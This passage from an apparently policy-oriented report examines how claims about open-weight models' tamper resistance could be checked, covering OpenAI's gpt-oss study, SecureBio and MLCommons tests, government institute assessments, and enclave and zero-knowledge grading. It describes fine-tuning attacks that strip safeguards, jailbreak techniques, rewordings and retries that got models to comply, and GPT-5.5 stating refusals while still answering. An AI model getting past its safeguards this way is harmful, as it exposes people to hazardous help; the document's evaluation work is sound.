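OpenAI partly addressed one recommendation, which was to set clear criteria for the High level, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI decides through "a holistic process" that also weighs threats and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds fixed before testing. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them. The model card gives expert scores for four of its five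 biology tests but does not state how many of them a model must beat. Even an outsider who accepted every grade could not work out whether the model had reached High. The whole comparison depends on o3 being below High, which OpenAI decided by the same unpublished rule. METR suggests that developers could show their thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before each round of testing, and update them when the tests change.

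METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to submit its post to OpenAI for review and approval. OpenAI requested one material edit. METR's discussion of the criteria for High had compared the published paper with an earlier draft, and METR removed the comparison because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. METR reports that the edit did not change its conclusions, but the deleted passage concerned the recommendation that METR considers unfinished, and readers cannot see what the draft contained.

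### What SecureBio's tests added

SecureBio also ran four automated tests on the fine-tuned model, covering particular pathogens, common methods in molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and biology that only a few specialists know. According to Wallace and colleagues, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

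This is less reassuring than OpenAI's own tests, where gpt-oss trailed o3 on three of four. Being below o3 was the main evidence that gpt-oss was below High. SecureBio also set the model design tasks and probed it by hand. OpenAI, which wrote both summaries, describes the overall finding as below o3 in reliability and depth.

Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished, so OpenAI itself compared gpt-oss with them. SecureBio's work therefore supports the claim about o3 more directly than the claim that other open-weight models had already caught up.

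### Kinds of outside assessment

METR notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, calls reviews like METR's "methodology reviews". The Forum's report on the subject classifies third-party assessments by what the outsider is asked to do, and the gpt-oss study used only some of these types.

| Assessment | What outsiders do | In the gpt-oss study |
|---|---|---|
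| Replication testing | Run the developer's tests again | None reported |
| Methodology review | Assess whether the tests and attack are sound | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang |
| Holistic review | Assess whether the evidence justifies the safety conclusion | None reported; an internal OpenAI group reviewed the testing |
| Open-ended assessment | Apply tests and methods of their own | SecureBio's tests |
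| Adversarial testing | Try to get past the safeguards | SecureBio probed the model by hand |
| Supplementation | Lend the developer expertise for its own tests | Gryphon Scientific helped to write questions |

The Forum groups replication, methodology review and holistic review as "confirmation", because they examine the developer's own work. It calls open-ended and adversarial testing "robustness" assessments, because outsiders use different methods to check whether the conclusion holds. Replication corresponds to a rerun, and a robustness assessment to a retest.

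Replication can reveal errors in how the developer carried out a test, unexpected sensitivity to the wording of a prompt, and bias in the scoring. It requires a nearly identical model and complete documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rubrics. An open-weight release largely provides the model. For a private test, the developer would have to give the reviewer the rubrics, and with them the hazardous material that this arrangement is meant to keep in one place.

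A methodology review needs less, and the Forum considers it most useful early, while the developer can still change the design. The gpt-oss reviewers joined at that stage. The Forum acknowledges that such a review cannot catch implementation errors or problems that appear only when the tests run.

The Forum's categories describe what its members do or have considered, and the Forum does not present them as standards. It expects outside assessment to complement a developer's internal work without replacing it.

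### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

Most outsiders never sit on a review panel and have only the developer's published report. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for these readers after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, the scores, the comparison with people, and the developer's conclusions.

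Several criteria cover the kind of information that METR could not get. A developer should state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, whether it chose them before testing, and what evidence would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also say whether it registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible outside body. Others cover how long the safety team had to consider the results before release and whether its members disagreed about them.

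STREAM says that any developer should predict how much better its model might perform over the next three to six months, as people find new ways to use it. If the weights will be public, the developer should also look 12 to 24 months ahead.

A developer can withhold hazardous details without losing credibility if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. The developer then doesn't have to publish the answer key or ask readers to take its word that the key is sound. The value of the statement depends on what the outside body examined. A biologist who has marked a sample of the answers can vouch for more than an official who has only confirmed that the key exists.

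STREAM assesses the reporting of tests, not their quality. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report could meet the standard while describing badly flawed tests, if it gives readers enough information to notice the flaws.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. There were seven criteria that none of the reports met. These included providing sample questions, fully describing how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating which results would have overturned the conclusions.

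The same comparison shows how knowing the method can expose a misleading score. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a SecureBio virology test with one correct option per question, which suggested no progress. On SecureBio's harder version, where a model must pick out every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. For gpt-oss, OpenAI switched to the latest version of its virology test after the reviewers' recommendations.

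### What a methodology review can and cannot catch

A reviewer who knows how the developer attacked and tested a model, but runs nothing, can catch:

- a weak attack, such as one that uses too little training data of the relevant kind;
- a test that is too easy to tell two models apart, or that measures general biology when the concern is weapons;
- questions whose answers a model could find online;
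- refusals that pass for ignorance, as when the released gpt-oss scored zero on the long-form questions because it would not answer them;
- an unequal comparison, such as one in which only some models can search the web;
- a conclusion that the evidence does not support, or one that depends on an unstated threshold.

The same reviewer is unlikely to catch:

- code that does something other than what the developer describes;
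- wrong marks, whether they come from a faulty reference answer or a poor grader;
- a lucky run, or a selection of the most reassuring runs;
- a difference between the model tested and the model released (OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and reports that its abilities were similar);
- false reporting by the developer.

The re-examination of TAR and RepNoise suggests how much the second list matters. A reviewer working from a description would probably have caught TAR's misleading average over similar attacks, but Qi and colleagues found most of the other faults only by running or reading the code.

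Defenders of developer grading can reply that reviewers can do more than read a description. They can ask for repeated runs and for transcripts, which may show that a model failed because a tool broke or that a grader rejected a good answer. METR saw transcripts, although they came from o4-mini. If a developer also supplied transcripts and grades from the final model, a reviewer with the right expertise could regrade a sample. The reviewer would see correct answers to hazardous questions, but a few vetted people could do this without a public release. OpenAI reports that the trusted biosecurity expert did one such check on its long-form grader, but it reports no regrading of the gpt-oss answers by any of the three outside reviewers.

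## The case for grading by a trusted third party

If a developer can show hazardous answers to a few vetted reviewers, it could also hand all of the grading to an independent body, which would score every model with the same private questions and rules.

A shared test makes scores comparable. If one developer reports a recovered capability of 30% on its own private test and another reports 45% on a different one, readers can't tell from the scores which safeguard held better. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit whose tests OpenAI used on gpt-oss, publishes a dashboard of scores for models from nine companies and runs each test with identical settings for all of them.

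A developer that grades its own model also chooses which tests to report. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) chose its own nine tests in advance, including two that are not public, and found the model about as capable as one released eight months earlier. On a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74%, five points behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On CAISI's private programming test, PortBench, it scored 44% and trailed by 16 points. The two tests measure different skills, so the wider gap does not prove that DeepSeek trained on the public problems. CAISI measured general ability, but a developer grading its own model's tamper resistance could also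 choose which tests to report.

Most developers of open-weight models publish no tampering tests. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and found such tests only for gpt-oss, although other developers may have run some without reporting them. An outside body could test all ten families without an invitation, because the weights are public.

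Public weights also make it easier to keep the test secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing of closed models has to protect both the developer's secrets and the evaluator's, and that current methods do little to protect the evaluator's. An open-weight developer has already published its main secret. A grading service can download the model and run it on its own computers, so the questions and answers never leave them.

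### Three ways to use a grading service

If the developer in the invented example gives its 200 questions and reference answers to an independent service, the outsider who repeated the fine-tuning attack can get a score for her tampered copy. What she can learn from the score depends on what she sends the service.

The outsider could send only the 200 responses. The service marks 58 of them correct, or 29%. This is close to the developer's 30%, which suggests that the developer described its attack accurately and graded it fairly. This is the cheapest option because the service needs no hardware to run the model. However, the outsider must have the questions, and the service cannot verify where the responses came from. A developer could lower the score by submitting responses from a weaker model, and a rival could raise it by submitting answers from a textbook.

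She could send the tampered weights instead. The service would then run the questions itself, choose the settings and ask again when the model refuses. It could also test the model on harmless subjects to check whether the attack had broken it. The transfer has to be secure because a tampered model that answers hazardous questions is dangerous.

A service can run a model badly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in 2026, warns that a model may perform worse if the evaluator compresses its weights or formats the prompts wrongly. CAISI reproduced the developer's published result on a public science test before relying on its own scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A tampered copy has no published score to match, but a service could run this check on the safeguarded original.

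With either kind of submission, the service can grade every response correctly and still confirm a false claim. Suppose the outsider follows the developer's recipe, but its training settings are too weak to recover much knowledge. The service correctly reports a score of about 30%. With better settings, the same amount of fine-tuning would have recovered 110 correct answers (55%), close to the unprotected model's 62%. The safeguard has failed, but an independent body has publicly confirmed a score that makes it appear to work.

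To find out how much capability an attacker could recover, the service has to download the safeguarded weights, try a range of attacks and report the one that recovers the most. This retest takes far more computing and skill than marking responses. The service's own attacks may also be too weak, so its highest score is only a lower limit on what a real attacker could recover.

| What the service receives | What its score checks | What can still mislead |
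|---|---|---|
| Responses | Whether the grades are right | The responses may come from another model, and the attack may be weak |
| Tampered weights | How much this copy knows | The attack may be weak |
| Safeguarded weights | Whether the safeguard holds against the service's own attacks | A real attacker may do better |

If the service searches for the strongest attack by trying 40 settings on the same 200 questions and reporting the highest score, part of that score may be luck. A similar problem arises when evaluators adjust their prompts to get the best out of a model. For that case, the Network's guide suggests making the adjustments on 70–80% of the questions and taking the final score from the other 20–30%, which nobody has looked at.

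For a 200-question test, that would leave 40 to 60 questions. A score of 15 out of 50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 44%, while 60 out of 200, which is also 30%, has an interval of about 24% to 37%. A service that runs its own attacks therefore needs a longer private test, or it could tune the attacks on public proxy questions and save the private ones for the final score.

The gpt-oss study came closest to a submission of tampered weights, although OpenAI, not SecureBio, carried out the attack.

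### SecureBio's private tests

SecureBio's tests range from general laboratory knowledge to work with particular dangerous pathogens. Its best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, and a model must pick out every correct option. Another, World Class Biology, has 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of experts have. Its rubrics list what an answer must and must not contain.

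SecureBio has published its rules for testing developers' models. In a private test, it does not give the developer the solutions or other scoring information. It reports only overall statistics, so that the developer cannot tell which tasks its model failed and train for those. Developers may not train on any part of the tests. SecureBio claims that its procedures would prevent harmful misuse even if a developer broke this rule, but does not explain how.

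SecureBio also keeps a holdout set of test items that it shares with nobody outside, and it regularly compares a model's scores on these items with its scores on the rest. If a model does much better on the items that others have seen, those items have probably leaked or the developer has tuned the model to them. SecureBio puts canary strings in its tests, which are unique pieces of text that make it possible to search for leaked copies.

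These rules protect the test but make grades harder to check. In the invented example, the outsider would receive a single percentage. She could not tell which responses the service had marked correct, so she could not challenge a bad mark. With more detailed scores or repeated submissions, she could learn more about the hidden answers.

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model, gives an idea of what such a service can deliver. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. The later version scored 52.0% on the virology test, 64.7% on the test about dangerous human pathogens, 56.2% on molecular biology and 53.2% on World Class Biology. It outscored every human expert who had taken the virology test.

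Refusals also complicated the assessment, as they would any tampering test. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the pathogen questions but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. SecureBio reports both the refusal rate and a score that excludes refused questions. In a separate set of protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 often declined and then gave a partly or fully correct answer. On one task it made a refusal statement in every run and still scored points, so a grader that stopped reading at the refusal would have underestimated its capability.

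Three of SecureBio's biologists also spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5. They found that some changes of wording weakened its refusals, but SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get past them. It did not modify the weights either, so the assessment does not show how the model would behave after tampering.

SecureBio says it runs its private tests for "the model developers and other relevant stakeholders". An academic group with a tampered open-weight model might count as a stakeholder, but the rules do not describe a way to apply.

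### What MLCommons publishes and keeps back

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, shows how much a grader can publish about a test it keeps private. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight open-weight models. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. The benchmark puts 264 hazardous requests to each model, first in plain form and then disguised by known jailbreak techniques. The requests cover eleven kinds of hazard, including weapons capable of mass harm.

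The main measure is the resilience gap, RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack), where NVR is the share of responses that do not violate the benchmark's safety standard. On average, attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points. The rise was largest for violent crime and weapons.

These figures do not measure tamper resistance, because the benchmark assumes an attacker who can only send prompts. It explicitly excludes changes to the weights and attacks that need access to the model's internal state. A model with a small gap might still lose its safeguards after a few minutes of fine-tuning. A tampering benchmark could use the same paired design, asking the model each question before and after an attack on its weights.

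The disclosure rules would carry over to a tampering benchmark too. MLCommons sorts its evidence as follows:

| Evidence | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade and resilience gap | Public |
| Results for each hazard and each category of attack, pooled across the eight models | Public |
| Scoring rubric, rules for what counts as a violation, stages of the automated grader and its error rates | Public |
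| Exact attacks, disguised prompts and attack code | Authorised reviewers |
| The grader's component models, its prompts and its decision thresholds | Authorised reviewers |
| Each model's responses, human annotations and scoring records | Authorised reviewers |

Authorised auditors and researchers could therefore regrade a model's responses from the stored records. In the only such review that Maple and colleagues mention, a member organization examined how MLCommons had implemented the attacks. That review was not independent of the consortium, and the paper does not mention anyone outside the consortium regrading the responses.

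MLCommons also withholds each model's results by hazard. It intends to publish them only with margins of error, which it cannot yet calculate properly because its automated grader still makes too many mistakes. For weapons, it expects to keep publishing only pooled figures, which would show how eight models did together. A tamper-resistance claim is about one model, so a service for checking such claims would have to publish at least one hazard score per model or let authorised reviewers confirm the developer's figure.

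### Government institutes as graders

Several governments have set up institutes that test AI models. The UK's, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was using private hazardous questions by May 2024. According to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024), the institute asked five leading models more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions. Several models answered about as well as people with PhD-level training. The institute identified the models only by colours, so outsiders could not match a score to a particular release.

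The institutes now name the open-weight models they test. These are the main examples from 2026.

| Model | Institute | Private or in-house tests | Tampering before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Programming and abstract reasoning | None reported |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Programming, hijacking of AI agents, refusal of cyber and biology requests | None |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | 70 cyber tasks and simulated network attacks | None reported |
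| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | A simulated network attack | None reported |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the clearest on tampering. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so it could have modified them, but it says it tested no model whose built-in safeguards had been removed. It acknowledges that anyone hosting an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

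CAISI's private biology test scores whether a model complies with a sensitive request and how much detail it gives, without checking accuracy. It would not measure recovered capability, because a tampered model could score highly by inventing a detailed but useless procedure.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few retries were enough to get it to comply. UK AISI did no special work to improve the models' performance and expects its scores are slightly too low. An attacker who fine-tuned either model for cyber work might do better.

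*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, a few days before the weights were due to be released. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, so the institutes had no refusals to remove.

UK AISI also worked with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the University of Oxford on the long fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, which relied mainly on public questions. The institute can run a long attack and has private tests of its own, but none of the assessments in the table combines the two.

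The institutes choose the models themselves. UK AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because they were candidates for the most capable open-weight model in cyber. None of the 2026 assessments mentions a way for an outside researcher to submit responses or a tampered model for grading.

### What graders should tell the public

The International Network brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It does not run a shared grading service, but its guide is meant for third-party evaluators, who might run one. The guide does not cover adversarial testing of safeguards, so it offers no method for testing tamper resistance, but much of its advice still applies. An evaluator should use the same rubric and grader for every model, and check an AI grader against human judgments on a representative sample. The evaluator should also keep complete logs of the model's responses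 and the grader's decisions, along with the model version and settings. A second expert could then regrade the responses years later without the original model.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute argued in *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026) that evaluators should be as open as they safely can be. They should always state the test's purpose and method, the model version, the uncertainty in the score and any conflict of interest. They may withhold hazardous questions, details of successful attacks, and questions that would lose their value if developers trained on them. Instead of publishing a hazardous dataset, they can describe how experts wrote and checked it, and perhaps publish made-up examples.

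The Canadian institute distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer, which may need detailed findings to fix its model. Giving developers those findings would conflict with SecureBio's practice of giving them only summary scores. A developer that learned which hazardous questions its tampered model had answered could improve the safeguard, or merely suppress those answers. A grading service could describe the general area of weakness without revealing the individual questions.

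The Canadian institute also suggests that impartial third parties should keep the held-out data. It says that withholding a small share of a test is not enough, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar training material.

The Canadian institute recommends a confidence interval that covers how a model would do on a different set of similar questions. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's virology score as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3 points, but with only 322 questions, the recommended interval would be about five points either way. SecureBio's margin presumably reflects only the variation between repeated runs. If a grading service reported such a narrow margin for a tampering test, a small difference between two safeguards could look meaningful.

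### Objections

Critics doubt that one body could grade everything. *TamperBench* needed 7,560 scored runs to search for the strongest attacks on 21 models, and a service that ran the attacks itself would have to repeat that search for each new release. It could instead search with public questions and use the private test only on the strongest version of each attack, so that only 189 runs would need private grading. The attack that recovers the most public knowledge is probably often the one that recovers the most hazardous knowledge, though it may not always be.

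The service can also save effort by running light tests first. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's AI evaluation institute recommends this to evaluators with limited resources, to see whether there is a problem worth pursuing. If a light attack breaks the safeguard, the service can stop there, but if it fails, the service still has to try stronger attacks.

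Computing costs depend mainly on who runs the attack. UK AISI estimates that one long run of its network simulation cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Grading a few hundred written answers should cost even less. But in its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing, and no service could spend that much on every model. The developer could instead run an attack stronger than any the service could afford and send the service the tampered weights. The service could also run cheaper attacks on the safeguarded model, in case the developer had not really tried.

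Expert time is harder to save. SecureBio's biologists spent 22 hours on GPT-5.5 alone, and somebody has to write new questions when old ones leak or become too easy. A shared service at least pays for the questions once, instead of each developer commissioning its own.

Queues are a particular problem for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw the weights if a bad grade arrives after release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated July 8, about three weeks after the model's release. Earlier testing can be less thorough. The institutes could run only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted.

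SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5 suggests a service can produce scores quickly if it gets access before release. A university group with a new safeguard would probably wait longer than a large company, since institutes give priority to the most capable models. A service that only graded responses would be quick enough to offer to such groups. MLCommons's general safety benchmark has a public practice set alongside its private official one. A similar practice set for tamper resistance would let researchers find obvious failures before they joined the queue.

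The most serious objection is that a single grader's mistakes would affect every result. Suppose the service's answer key is too strict and rejects a quarter of all correct responses. The safeguarded model in the invented example would then have answered 80 questions correctly, not the reported 60, and the unprotected model about 165, not 124. The ratio between the two would hardly change, so the safeguard would still appear to halve the model's knowledge. But the public would believe that the attack had recovered 20 fewer pieces of hazardous knowledge than it had. If the key also penalised the clumsy writing that fine-tuning can produce, the comparison would be wrong too.

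A model's scores can differ even when the same institute runs the same public test. CAISI's assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing software exploits. The joint assessment with UK AISI, published two weeks later, gives 24%. Different settings may explain the gap, and anyone can investigate because the test is public. If scores on a private test differed, only the grader could investigate.

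A service can limit the damage from its mistakes by correcting them in public, as SecureBio promises to do, and by keeping logs that an authorised second grader can check. Relying on one body also lets that body decide what the public sees. In August 2026 the US congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained in a letter to the Commerce Department that CAISI had stopped publishing some of its results.

Joint testing, like UK AISI and CAISI's work on Kimi K3, spreads the work but produces one shared result. Two services with separate questions could expose each other's errors, but each would need its own experts and its own store of hazardous answers, and each additional store could leak.

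## The case for technical proof that a hidden test was run as stated

Supporters of technical proof would make one grader's work checkable instead of adding a second grader. The score would come with evidence that anyone could verify without seeing the test. It would then matter much less who graded the model, and even its developer could do it.

### Committing to a test in advance

The simplest tool is a cryptographic commitment, which can be made with a hash function. This function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash, or to recover the file from its hash.

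In the invented example, the developer could put its 200 questions, the reference answers, the grading rules and the pass threshold into one file, T. It would add a long random number, r, and publish the hash before running the test:

c = H(T ‖ r)

H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. The random number prevents guessing. If the developer hashed only a whole-percentage threshold, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

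Suppose the developer set a maximum passing score of 35%, but the tampered model answers 78 of the 200 questions correctly (39%). Without a commitment, the developer could discard 30 of the correctly answered questions as flawed and report 48 out of 170, or 28%. It could also tighten the answer key, or claim that the maximum had always been 40%. With a commitment, a vetted reviewer who sees the file can hash it and detect any change. OpenAI could have published a hash of the gpt-oss thresholds it withheld from METR.

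A commitment also makes two scores comparable. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) suggest publishing the hash of a private test so that readers know two models faced the same test (*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*). They concede that a single score on a test nobody has seen is uninformative by itself.

The developer can still cheat in other ways. It could publish hashes of ten tests and later mention only the one with the lowest score, unless it had said in advance what each hash was for. It could try the test privately and commit to it only once it liked the result. It could also invent the score, because the hash fixes only the contents of the file, not what happens afterwards.

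### How a chip can sign a score

To show that the score came from the test, the grader can run the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how outsiders can tell what an enclave is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that identify genuine chips. The chip uses its secret numbers to derive a signing key. As software loads, the chip hashes each layer and signs the result, producing a statement called an attestation. Outsiders can interpret the attestation if they can rebuild the software from its public source code and get the same hashes.

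*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a procedure for testing AI models when the developer and the auditor do not trust each other.

1. The enclave starts from a public software image, creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and publishes an attestation that links the public key to that image.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer encrypts the model with the enclave's key, and the auditor does the same with the test questions and the audit program.
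3. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the audit program in a sandbox, an isolated area where faulty or malicious code cannot interfere with the rest of the software. The program produces one overall result.
4. The enclave signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model, the audit program and the questions. It posts the statement to a public log and shuts down.

Anyone can then look up the entry, check the signature and compare the hashes. However, the paper's pseudocode passes the hashes to the signing step but not the result, although the text describes the signature as covering both. A system built exactly to the pseudocode would let someone attach a different score to a genuine signature.

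Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which have no graphics processor (GPU). They ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and stored its weights at 4-bit precision to save memory. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which covered summarising, general knowledge and toxic output. The accuracy figures below are for the general knowledge benchmark.

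| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4-bit model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave, 4-bit model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Based on the paper's figures, the enclave is about 48 times as expensive per token as a GPU. It is 2.2 times as expensive as an ordinary processor, which is 21.7 times as expensive as a GPU. The paper describes the enclave as 21.7 times as expensive as a GPU, but its table shows that this figure is for the ordinary processor.

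Even so, a small test would be affordable. If each of the 200 answers in the invented example ran to 500 tokens, the enclave would take about 15 hours and cost less than $6. The lower accuracy is a bigger concern. Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to the compressed weights and a shorter limit on how much text the model can handle. In a tampering test, lower accuracy would make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

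Newer GPUs have their own enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues expected these to cut the overhead to about five times, and Trask and colleagues put the slowdown on Nvidia's H100 below 5%. Their method has run on only one GPU at a time, and they describe clusters of GPUs as the next step. Until then, the largest open-weight models will fit on one GPU only with heavy compression.

### Pilots with government institutes and Google

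OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with private data, ran the first pilot in 2024 with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test of GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. The enclave accounted for only 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that this pilot protected no real secrets, since the model and the data were both public.

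*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a more realistic trial with Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing nonprofit, tested it on MLCommons prompts that no model had processed before, including some on biological and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts. According to OpenMined, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

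The 2026 technical report by Trask and colleagues describes the remaining gaps. The model relied on proprietary code that AVERI could not fully inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hashes, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's services signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI had to trust the company whose model it was testing. The attestation covered the running of the model but not the grading, because AVERI's staff decrypted and scored the responses afterward.

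Governments are still at the research stage. CAISI agreed in March 2026 to study private evaluation methods with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The UK government's call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, lists secure hardware for AI among the areas that need advances.

### Proofs that do not depend on a chip maker

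Anyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the company that made the chip. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It is a piece of data that lets anyone check that a stated computation gave a stated output, without revealing the secret inputs.

South and colleagues applied such proofs to AI evaluation in 2024, mainly for models with private weights and public test questions. For each question, the owner proves that a model whose weights have a given hash produced the answer. Another proof can combine these and reveal only the overall accuracy. Checking a proof is quick, but producing one took 46 minutes for a language model with 250,000 parameters, about 1/32,000 the size of Llama-3.1-8B. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it generates.

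Proofs have since become much faster to produce. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took 2,646 seconds per token on a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, the 100,000 tokens in the invented example would take more than eight years. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compiles reported times for published systems, which range from about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. At those rates, the same job would take between half an hour and 25 hours. These systems differ in model size, hardware and what they prove, so the range is only a rough guide.

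Some of the savings come from proving less. *Sable* (2026) needs 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM, a 2024 system, partly because it ran on a faster GPU. But it does not yet hide secret inputs, which a private test requires. Other systems check only a random sample of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this for models of up to 70 billion parameters, although its largest result comes from a single run. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports that at its default settings a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10% takes 6.6 times as many samples, but a dishonest grader might need to change only one token, from "correct" to "incorrect".

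Song also points out that full zero-knowledge systems prove a simplified version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, and its output can drift from the original's over long responses. A tester could run the simplified version on purpose, but its score might differ from that of the model people download.

### Applying this to an open-weight model

Most of these methods are designed for closed models, where the developer hides the weights and the evaluator hides the test. With an open-weight model, only the test has to be hidden, which Trask and colleagues call trivial for an evaluator who downloads the weights. But outsiders still need a reason to believe the score, so attestation is useful even when the weights are public.

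Technical proof is also easier to provide for an open-weight model than for a closed one. The developer of a closed model may want to hide parts of its code, so the auditor needs a guarantee that the hidden code cannot copy the test questions and send them out. An open-weight model can run on public software that anyone can inspect. Anyone can also hash the published weights and confirm that the enclave tested the released model.

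In the invented example, the developer publishes the hash of its test file, and the outsider later fine-tunes her copy of the model. She checks the enclave's attestation and sends in the tampered weights. The enclave runs the 200 questions, grades the responses and signs a statement containing the score, 60 out of 200, and the hashes of the program, her weights and the test file. She confirms that the hashes in the statement match her copy of the weights and the test-file hash the developer published. She repeats the process with the unprotected model, which scores 124. This shows that both scores came from the same questions and grading rules, although she has never seen the reference answers.

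Other readers know only that some set of weights scored 60. She can't safely publish the tampered copy to show where it came from, but an enclave could attest to the attack as well. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that signs statements linking a fine-tuned model to its starting weights, training data and settings. Large training sets don't fit in protected memory, and training usually draws examples in random order, so the system hashes each example as it loads and combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on order. The overhead was below 11% for common operations. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) has the same goal but uses zero-knowledge proofs, and reports 41 to 59 seconds to cover 512 tokens on models with one to two billion parameters.

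Attesting an attack would add little if the outsider used a published recipe, because others could rerun the attack. Attestation would be more useful for OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss, which used private data and software. OpenAI could have used a signed record to show how many training steps it ran while keeping the data private.

### When the grader is an AI model

An AI model that grades open-ended answers has to run inside the enclave too. If the enclave sent the responses to a model on another company's servers, that company would receive the rubric and any correct answers to hazardous questions. The attestation would show that the program had sent the responses, but not which model graded them or how.

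In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used an enclave to prove that a safety filter had checked an AI agent's responses. In simulated attacks, their verification detected every change to the filter's code, the signed document or the response. But one filter was an AI model that they reached through an outside service, so users still had to decide whether to trust that service. That filter also caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was safe. They warn developers not to advertise such an attestation as proof of safety.

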